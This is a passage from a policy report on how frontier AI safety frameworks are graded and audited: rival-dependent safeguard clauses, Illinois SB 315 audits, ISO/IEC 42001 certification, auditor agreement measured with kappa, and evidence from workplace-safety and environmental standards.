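Small disagreements between graders can add up. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a grader who scored 20 of them 25 points higher would raise a company's total from 18% to about 26%. Many sentences in the frameworks can be graded in more than one way. When a company says it "may consider" a pause, a strict grader might give no credit because the company has promised nothing, while a lenient one might give some credit for mentioning a pause.

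Graders can also disagree about what a good framework looks like. Stelling and colleagues favour safeguards that a company specifies in advance, because outsiders can then check whether it has implemented them. Anthropic used to list the controls for future capability levels, but it now considers such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer must make. Someone who shares that view would grade the new policy more generously. Lists can indeed become outdated, but it is much harder to prove that a company has broken a promise to make a strong argument than a promise to use specific controls.

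### Promises and practice

The study grades documents, and its limitations section warns that companies may not do what they have written. A company may also have good safeguards that it hasn't described. A low score doesn't necessarily mean high risk, because a company with weaker models may do less harm with a thin framework than a leading developer does with a thorough one.

The AI Safety Index comes closer to assessing what companies do, because it covers more than their frameworks. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report goes further, though only for one company and one type of risk, because METR saw the unredacted evidence. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, but that review deliberately excludes "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time without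 judging whether its safeguards work.

Evaluators may soon be able to see more. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given METR and two other organisations "employee-like access" to its models. If other developers did the same, one evaluator could ask the same questions about several companies and compare what they do.

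### Clauses about rivals

Some frameworks let a developer change its safeguards because of what a competitor does. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its own conditions, it must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

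GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, its commitments to delay have been weaker. They depend on its competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic has three close competitors and only two of them have strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case, but it hasn't promised to.

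The policy also covers decisions that rely on marginal risk, the argument that a company's systems add relatively little to the danger other systems already pose. If Anthropic uses that argument when the risk across the industry is high, it must report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report.

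These clauses make the developer a judge of equivalence. OpenAI has to decide whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", much as California's emergency office decides whether a federal rule is "substantially equivalent". But a developer may relax its own safeguards if it finds its rival's inadequate, which gives it a financial incentive that the California office doesn't have. The developer also lacks evidence, because its competitors have little reason to show it their internal tests. In food safety, by contrast, the exporting country has to demonstrate that its measure works. Anthropic admits that it will often not know for certain which of its scenarios applies.

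One reason for such clauses is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful company pauses while a careless one continues, the careless one sets the pace of development, and the careful one may lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic gives this as its reason for the change. The clauses are also more honest than an unconditional promise that a company would drop under pressure. A company can rewrite a voluntary framework at any time, and OpenAI's conditions at least require OpenAI to tell the public.

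A company can add risk by relaxing its safeguards even if they remain stricter than a rival's, which weakens the argument from marginal risk. Suppose one company's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and its rival's stop 90%. The first company then relaxes its filters to 92%. If someone tries each system once and the two attempts are independent, the chance of getting through at least one rises from about 11% (1 − 0.99 × 0.90) to about 17% (1 − 0.92 × 0.90). The increase comes from attackers whom the rival's filters stop, since those who can already get everything from the rival gain nothing.

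Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards collectively. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival doesn't prevent this, because the minimum falls whenever the rival weakens its safeguards. As with the moving baseline, small reductions can add up to a large one. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

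In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that good practices spread (Amodei, 2026), which counts against his own company's clause. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. His evidence is anecdotal and he has a stake in the conclusion. But if he is right, a company that keeps its safeguards while a rival drops them puts pressure on the rival, an effect that a marginal risk calculation leaves out.

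In late November 2026 Anthropic delayed a new model by six weeks because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough, even though the delay gave competitors time to catch up. This one delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if it were falling far behind. Johnson notes that Amodei also suggested Anthropic wouldn't stand by while competitors passed it.

An outside judge would remove the conflict of interest and could demand evidence from every developer. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that third parties decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Until such a judge exists, developers could at least set a minimum in advance, such as the share of attacks their filters must stop, and promise not to go below it whatever a rival does.

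## Would two auditors reach the same verdict?

Two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same company, even when they work from the same text. They may examine different records, ask different questions, or disagree about what is enough to comply. So anyone comparing two frameworks also has to compare who checks compliance and how. International accreditation makes auditors' methods more alike, but it doesn't guarantee that they will reach the same verdict. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but auditors don't yet have settled standards for that work.

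### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check whether a procedure exists, whether the company follows it, or whether it works. Suppose the company with the ranking software updates its model every month and has a written procedure for testing each version for bias before release. The figures in this example are invented.

An auditor checking only that the procedure exists can read it and pass the company. To find out whether the company follows it, the auditor needs the test records. Suppose the company skipped the test for one of last year's 12 versions. An auditor who examines three versions at random has a 25% chance of picking the untested one. If two auditors each choose three versions independently, they will reach different verdicts 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), and both will miss the problem 56% of the time. They can disagree without either making a mistake, and would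 have to examine all 12 versions to be sure of agreeing.

Checking whether the procedure works is harder. The company might run every test on applications for warehouse jobs, while its customers mostly hire engineers. The records would be complete, but the tests could miss that the software wrongly rejects women who apply for engineering jobs much more often than men. To notice this, an auditor would have to run new tests or know enough about hiring software to question the choice of data. Two auditors could read the same files and still disagree about whether the data was good enough.

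### The chain behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A certification body audits the company and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) added rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006. These cover auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, sampling at companies with several sites, remote audits, and surveillance between certifications. The standard also has a mandatory annex on audit time, which matters because an auditor with less time will see fewer records.

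Certification bodies need specific competence criteria because the market is new, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). For 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, they could audit companies against it without a published standard for such audits. A customer who receives a certificate from that period could ask whether the certification body has since adopted ISO/IEC 42006.

An accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany or ANAB in the United States, assesses the certification body and can use ISO/IEC 42006 to do so. Assessors from other accreditation bodies then check the accreditation body against ISO/IEC 17011, a process called peer evaluation. Regional groups of accreditation bodies support this process and undergo evaluation themselves every four years, according to *International recognition*, a page by IAAC, the group for the Americas.

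Accreditation bodies that pass can join an international arrangement for recognising one another's work. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) used to run separate arrangements, but they have merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which began operations on 1 January 2026 (ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*). The new body is introducing a single arrangement to cover what both earlier ones covered (NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026)). ILAC says the old marks remain valid during the transition, so an IAF mark doesn't mean a certificate has lapsed.

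Recognition has several levels, including one for the accreditation body's own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011 and another for the type of activity it accredits, such as testing. An accreditation body may therefore be recognized for some activities but not others. The American customer should check that its supplier's certification body is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and that the accreditation body's international recognition covers that standard.

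Peer evaluators assess the accreditation body, which assesses the certification body, which audits the company, which tests the software. Only the company examines the software directly. The outside checks should remove careless auditors and make the rest work in similar ways. But nobody in this chain has to have a second auditor repeat the audit, so a company that passed by luck may never find out.

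Kuch and Kirmes, who both work at DAkkS, argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place. They say objective measures are still missing, for instance of how much bias a dataset may contain or when a model counts as robust. Without such measures, two laboratories could both test the same dataset carefully and disagree about whether it passes. Kuch and Kirmes want standardised tests, possibly with synthetic reference datasets that every laboratory could use.

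Employees of an accreditation body call certification of the management system the "only trust anchor available" for complex models whose behaviour is hard to predict. Their jobs may incline them to this view. But their account also suggests that auditors examine the organisation partly because there is no agreed way to measure the model.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment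 depend on the result.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety framework. The auditor must explain the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report.

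Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. State officials may therefore be unable to follow an auditor's reasoning on the most sensitive questions, or to compare it with another auditor's. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.

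The independence rules still let the developer choose and pay its auditor. The developer can't pay extra for a favourable report, but it can hire a different auditor the following year, which gives auditors an incentive to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. It also recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, in either direction.

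Lawyers already describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper and Morrison Foerster write that the auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Cooley describes an audit of compliance with the act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, does the same. An auditor who took this wider view might also check whether the developer reported incidents on time and protected whistleblowers. Two auditors could then disagree about a developer that followed its framework but reported an incident late.

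### Auditing a developer against its own promises

Critics of SB 315 object that the auditor mostly checks a developer against a framework the developer wrote. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every new model, and does so for four of its five models. Another promises only that it "may" consult outsiders, and never does. Only the first has departed from its framework, so the more careful developer could receive the worse report. A developer must address every required topic in its framework, but it can say very little about each one. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the law, concedes that nobody can meaningfully audit commitments as vague as the second developer's.

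Industry groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, called the audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are much clearer for company accounts than for AI models. In May the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor (CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Legislators then specified who may conduct audits. The industry group TechNet still complained that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements.

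The NYU Stern Center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise and methods. It also argues that a modest audit avoids the hardest disputes. An auditor doesn't need an agreed measure of safety to check whether a developer kept its promises. This argument works well for specific promises, because two auditors are much more likely to agree on whether a developer ran a named test before release than on whether the test was adequate. However, readers learn less about the model from the narrower verdict.

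Some auditors may do more than check that a developer followed its own framework. Cooley expects AI audits to involve judgements about catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit includes. It also wants other states to set substantive standards for the frameworks, so that a developer could no longer pass an audit by promising little.

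California considered giving the auditing profession longer to develop. A 2025 version of the state's SB 53 would have required yearly audits of developers against their own safety protocols, starting only in 2030, according to the California State Assembly. The final law has no audit requirement.

### Levels of assurance

An auditor who tests a model for three weeks and one who spends six months inside the company may both report that they found no serious problems, but their reports don't deserve the same confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels", so that readers would know how much an auditor could have detected. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier models (Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit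 institute* (2026)).

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks, with outside access to the model and limited internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with deeper access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in other areas, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
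| 3 | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

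Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible but thought both might become possible in 2027 if significant investment began soon. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

SB 315 doesn't refer to these levels, but its central question is whether a developer follows its framework. A level 1 auditor can't detect a gap between documents and practice, so answering that question properly requires something close to a level 2 audit, which could cost $1 million or more. The maximum civil penalty for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, is $1 million, so a developer that cared only about money might skip the audit in the first year. But the penalty rises to as much as $3 million for later violations, and most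 large developers would probably also worry about their reputation.

The levels don't show what an audit covered, and neither do the ratings for firewalls and smart cards. A level 2 audit of cybersecurity therefore provides little information about biological weapons.

Two auditors could also reach opposite verdicts on the same company, and both be right, if one visited in March and the other in September. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each report to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. For example, if an auditor tested a model with its safety filters on, the report would lapse once the developer changed the filters.

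They also propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and a separate body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Licensing the verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan want the federal government to license the people who check frontier developers. Their draft Great American AI Act would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July 2026 they introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its number is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the AI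 bills Saxena counted had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and to an official at the Department of Commerce.

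This would answer the objection that developers write their own test, but it would give verifiers more to disagree about. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $1 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 expects $100 million of harm and approves the model. Another puts the chance at 1 in 100, expects $10 billion of harm and rejects it. Both applied the same definition, and the company's records can't show which estimate is right.

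Verifiers would also propose their own benchmarks and methods when they applied for a licence. The Commerce official would set minimum requirements for assessments and could license only applicants whose plans he or she found adequate in every part, which should exclude the weakest methods. Two licensed verifiers could still test the same model differently.

The bill gives verifiers a strong reason to be careful. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer did not carry out. But the official would first have to discover the failure. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years.

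Virginia has been more cautious. DLA Piper reports that a recent state law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers is feasible.

### Measuring agreement

The most direct way to test whether auditors agree is to have two of them examine the same firms without seeing each other's results. The share of firms on which they agree can be misleading, though, because two auditors who pass nearly every firm will often agree by chance. The table shows an invented example in which each auditor passes 90 of 100 firms and their verdicts are unrelated.

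| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A passes | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Auditor A fails | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The auditors agree on 82 of the 100 firms (81 that both pass and 1 that both fail). That is the agreement expected if each auditor chose ten firms to fail at random, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the table, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.

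Suppose two auditors assess the same 100 firms. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on the other 10, so that each passes 90 in total. They agree on 90% of firms, but they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Of the 15 firms that at least one auditor failed, both failed only 5. If each auditor had passed half of the firms, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. A certification body that advertises 90% agreement between its auditors should therefore also publish their pass rates.

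A study of AI auditors would need to record their first findings as well as their final verdicts, because Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before an auditor publishes the results. If every firm eventually passes, the auditors agree on 100% of the verdicts, even if their first lists of problems were completely different. Kappa can't be calculated in that case because the formula divides zero by zero.

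The study should also separate disagreements about evidence from disagreements about judgement. If both auditors receive the same file and reach different verdicts, the disagreement is about judgement. If they agree on the shared file but differ when each collects evidence alone, sampling is the more likely cause, as with the 12 versions of the ranking software. More audit time can reduce sampling differences, but reducing differences in judgement requires a clearer standard. Under SB 315, for instance, two auditors might find the same three deviations and disagree only about whether the developer had still "substantially" complied.

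Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the auditors were right. Both might accept bias tests run on warehouse job applications as evidence for software that ranks engineers. An accreditation body could look for shared errors like this by giving auditors a case file with known faults and counting how many each auditor finds.

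## Does following a process standard make the result safer?

Workplaces with a safety certificate tend to have fewer injuries than similar workplaces without one, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the certificate. An American study estimated that one widely used safety standard reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, while a Danish study of the same standard found no further improvement after certification. Such standards resemble ISO/IEC 42001 because they prescribe activities and leave the result to the firm. But the studies concern injuries and pollution, so they support the case for AI frameworks only by analogy, and even a proven average benefit wouldn't make two standards equivalent.

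### When required planning should work

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage they target: what a firm plans, what it does, or the harm and benefit that result. A technology-based rule prescribes a method or device, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance-based rule is an outcome-based requirement because it limits the result. Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan by looking for hazards, choosing its own ways of reducing them, and usually arranging training and monitoring. Much of the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 would fit this last description if a law made them compulsory.

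The best type of rule depends on how cheaply the government can measure results and how much the firms differ.

| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Technology-based or performance-based rule | Performance-based rule |
| Results are expensive to measure | Technology-based rule | Management-based rule |

A management-based rule seems to suit AI as a whole, for the same reasons that framework writers prefer process. Those reasons are weaker for a single use whose errors people can count.

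Requiring firms to plan can help because they know more about their own operations than the government does but don't always look for improvements. Suppose the company with the ranking software could spend €20,000 searching for faults, with a 30% chance of finding one whose correction would save it €50,000. The expected saving is €15,000, less than the search would cost, so the company doesn't search. If a rule makes it search, it will sometimes find a correction that benefits both the company and its applicants.

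The search might also find the fault from the earlier example, which would cost €200,000 to correct but only €15,000 a year in complaints if left alone. The company would then have a well-documented hazard and little financial reason to remove it. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms probably won't carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulator gets them to take its goals seriously.

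Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat processors to identify the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each, and monitor those points. Processors choose the limits themselves, much as companies choose their own risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001. But government inspectors can take their own samples, and a processor that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules however good its plan is.

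Massachusetts chose a much weaker version for toxic chemicals. Firms that use large quantities must write a plan to reduce them, and a state-authorised planner must certify it. The firms don't have to follow the plan, and the public can't see it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit falls somewhere between the two. The auditor checks whether the company carries out its plans, which Massachusetts doesn't require, but no inspector samples the software's decisions.

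### Selection and decoupling

Firms that seek a certificate may already differ from firms that don't, a problem known as selection. Suppose certified factories have 6 injuries a year per 100 workers and other factories have 9. If the certified factories already had 6 before they applied, their injury rate did not fall after certification.

Researchers often deal with selection by matching each certified firm with similar uncertified ones and comparing how the two groups change, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the injury rate falls from 7 to 5 in the certified group and from 7 to 6 in the matched group. Something other than certification, such as better machines, probably reduced injuries in both groups, so researchers attribute only the certified group's extra fall of 1 to certification.

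It removes any fixed difference between the groups, but not one that begins at about the same time as certification. For example, a new safety director might apply for a certificate and replace the most dangerous machines in the same year. The estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of the new machines, even if the director would have bought them anyway.

Decoupling means that a firm gets a certificate without really changing its practice. Managers write the manuals and show them to the auditor, while the staff work as before. If a study compares all certified firms with all uncertified ones, its certified group includes firms that didn't change, so its average understates the effect of following the standard properly.

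### Workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for today's ISO 45001. A firm could be certified without reaching any particular injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied the standard in the United States, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) in Denmark, and *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) in Spain. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) examined a similar certificate in Alberta, Canada.

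| Study | Certified group | Comparison group | Result in the certified group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | US workplaces, 1995 to 2016 | Matched workplaces, before and after certification | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Dyreborg and colleagues | 805 Danish workplaces | 12,297 matched workplaces, before and after certification | Risk of severe accidents 14% lower two years before certification and 15% lower three years after |
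| McLeod and Macpherson | 14,377 Alberta firms | 11,338 matched firms, before and after certification | 14% greater reduction in injuries that cause time off work |
| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues | 1,898 Spanish firms | 3,249 other firms, compared once | 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, against 62 |

The American study found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, but also that certification led to a larger fall in injuries than at matched workplaces. LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from a certification body, gives more detail from an earlier version of the study. The researchers had collected just over 1,300 certifications from ten certification bodies. Each additional injury or illness lowered a workplace's odds of adopting the standard within two years by 21%. The researchers also found some reduction in the most severe cases, but the estimate was imprecise.

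In Denmark, the certified workplaces were already safer two years before certification, and the gap hardly changed afterwards. Safer firms may have been more likely to apply. Dyreborg and colleagues point out that firms may also have improved while preparing for certification, in which case the standard would account for some of the early gap. Their figures can't separate the two explanations.

It isn't clear why the American and Danish results differ. The Danish researchers focused on severe accidents, but they also found no fall in reportable accidents overall. Their estimates have margins of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement. So OHSAS 18001 may reduce injuries, and the size of the reduction could depend on the country.

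Selection worked differently in Spain, where certificates were more common in dangerous industries. About 45% of building firms had one, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education. A simple comparison therefore makes certification look less useful than it is. After allowing for industry and size, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues still found slightly fewer minor accidents in certified firms, but their model explained less than 5% of the variation. Certified firms also had more fatal accidents per employee, although deaths are so rare that a few cases could explain the difference. Because the study compared firms at only one point in time, it can't show whether the certificate or the accident rate came first.

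The Spanish and American patterns can both be true if dangerous industries seek certificates more often and, within each industry, the safer workplaces are more likely to seek them.

The Alberta study shows why the choice of outcome matters. Injuries that caused time off work fell 14% more in certified firms than in similar firms, but disabling injuries, which also include those after which a worker stays on with lighter duties, fell only 3% more. Suppose a group of firms would have had 100 disabling injuries without certification, half with time off and half with lighter duties. A 14% reduction in injuries with time off leaves 43, and a 3% reduction in all disabling injuries leaves 97, so injuries with lighter duties rise from 50 to 54. The total falls by only three, although injuries with time off fall by seven.

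*An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (2018), an earlier report on the programme by McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, draws much the same conclusion. Part of the fall in time off probably came from firms offering injured workers modified duties. An AI developer could similarly improve a figure by, for example, recording fewer events as "serious" incidents.

Selection is a bigger problem for a regulator than for a customer. A customer who wants a safe supplier can use the certificate as a signal even if certification didn't make the firm safer, as long as safer firms are more likely to hold one. A regulator that wants to make certification compulsory needs to know that it causes improvement, because a certificate that every firm must have no longer distinguishes careful firms from the rest.

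### Pollution

When a law requires planning, careless firms must plan too. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) therefore studied 14 US states that introduced such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. Plants under the new laws reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to cut pollution at its source.

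This deals with selection by firms much better than a study of voluntary certificates can. But states still chose whether to pass the laws, and a state with a strong environmental movement might have both passed a planning law and put pressure on polluters in other ways. Total weight is also a rough measure of harm, because a kilogram of a mildly toxic chemical counts as much as a kilogram of a deadly one. Even so, this is probably the closest evidence on the effect of a legal duty such as Article 17 of the EU AI Act.

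Evidence on the voluntary environmental standard ISO 14001 is harder to interpret. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 US facilities, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. Certified facilities were violating clean air rules 11.4% of the time in 2000 and 2001, and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. But using a statistical model, Potoski and Prakash estimate the effect of certification at 7.7 percentage points, which they describe as about 25 days a year.

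The model gives a larger figure partly because it estimates that the certified facilities would otherwise have broken the rules more often than the rest. That estimate requires a variable that influences whether a facility joins but doesn't otherwise affect its compliance. Potoski and Prakash use the facility's past emissions, which they assume meet this condition because clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures instead of emission levels. That is plausible, but inspectors may also watch heavily polluting plants more closely. The result holds without this assumption, but the model then depends on a technical assumption about how the unmeasured differences between facilities are distributed. The true effect could therefore be much smaller than 25 days.

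A facility can also obey the rules and still pollute heavily. A companion study of over 3,000 facilities, *Covenants with weak swords*, found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. But Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, list several studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. They suggest the effect may depend on how much a facility already pollutes, since heavy polluters may seek a certificate mainly to reduce public pressure and inspections.

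### Certificates without change

ISO 14001 leaves much room for decoupling. Potoski and Prakash explain that a facility can keep its certificate without showing that it breaks fewer rules. It has to commit to doing better, and its management system counts as evidence of that commitment. They suspect that yearly outside audits keep most firms honest, and the managers and regulators they interviewed often agreed, but they didn't test this.

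Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that many firms seek certificates to improve their image and that the results in Spain may be weak because firms adopted the standard in name only. They can't confirm this from their data, which show whether a firm had a certificate but not whether its staff followed the procedures. They also note that many studies of quality and environmental standards have found that the benefits depend on how thoroughly a firm puts the standard into practice.

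Among certified firms in Alberta, those with lower audit scores generally had higher injury rates. This suggests that auditors were detecting real differences in safety, and that how thoroughly a firm follows the standard might matter. But low scores may have reflected problems that existed long before the firm joined the programme.

Firms with fewer than ten workers could use a simpler audit. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues found no clear link between these firms' injuries and either their certification or their audit scores. Many of the firms scored 100%, and the score can't distinguish those that worked safely from those that only had good paperwork. Firms also had a financial reason to join the programme, because certified firms that kept their claims below a target could save up to 20% on their compensation premiums.

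A study of a similar programme in Ontario also found that results varied between firms. Macpherson and colleagues compared 346 certified firms with 310 others between 2009 and 2020. Injuries that caused time off fell 28% more in the certified firms, but minor injuries that didn't cause time off fell no faster. They found no benefit for small firms or for firms outside construction, and warn that unmeasured differences between firms that chose certification and those that didn't may explain part of the benefit in construction. A software company should therefore not expect the average result to apply to it.

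### From injuries to AI

The theory of management-based regulation suits AI quite well, but the incentives differ from those in workplace safety. When a worker gets hurt, the employer loses labour and may pay higher insurance premiums, so a plan that prevents injuries often saves it money. When hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant suffers most of the harm and may never find out. A seller that finds the fault through an ISO/IEC 42001 risk assessment therefore has less reason to correct it than a factory has to repair a dangerous machine.

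Voluntary environmental standards also operated alongside binding laws. Potoski and Prakash found that facilities that adopted ISO 14001 complied better with clean air rules the government already enforced, and they don't claim that the standard would work as well if those rules were weaker. Many AI developers follow frameworks on matters where the law sets few limits, so a management system has few legal requirements to help them meet.

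Severe AI harms are also too rare for this kind of study. If a standard reduces incidents by 20%, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level need about 350 incidents in the uncertified group and 280 in a certified group of equal size. If each uncertified company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe incident in a year, they would need to observe about 350,000 company-years in each group. By comparison, Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of only 12 frontier developers.

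More common harms would be easier to study. An employer can process thousands of applications in a month, so researchers could measure wrongful rejections at many companies before and after certification. They would need to measure only the systems the certificate covers. According to LRQA, some earlier safety studies had figures only for whole firms, parts of which had no certificate. The same could happen with ISO/IEC 42001, because a company may limit its management system to one division.

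Time is another constraint, because ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023 and even the earliest certified companies are only now approaching the three years of follow-up that the Danish study had. Researchers studying the NIST AI RMF would first have to decide who counts as following it. Those studying frontier safety frameworks would struggle to find similar developers without one to compare.

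Incident counts can also mislead. US employers have kept records of workplace injuries for decades, yet the national survey captures only 40% to 70% of cases, according to an official estimate cited by David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency. Mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents is much newer, and California's requirement dates only from 2026.

A good framework can make a company look worse because it helps staff notice incidents. Suppose a company that follows one has 50 incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, while a company that doesn't has 100 and detects 30%. The first reports 40 incidents and the second reports 30, although the first had half as many. A fair comparison needs a count that doesn't depend on each company's own monitoring.

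### What an average benefit says about two standards

Good evidence that a standard reduces harm gives customers some reason to prefer a firm that follows it over a similar firm that follows none. It also rebuts the objection that process standards only ever produce paperwork. But each of these studies compares following a standard with following none, and showing that two standards are equivalent requires comparing them with each other.

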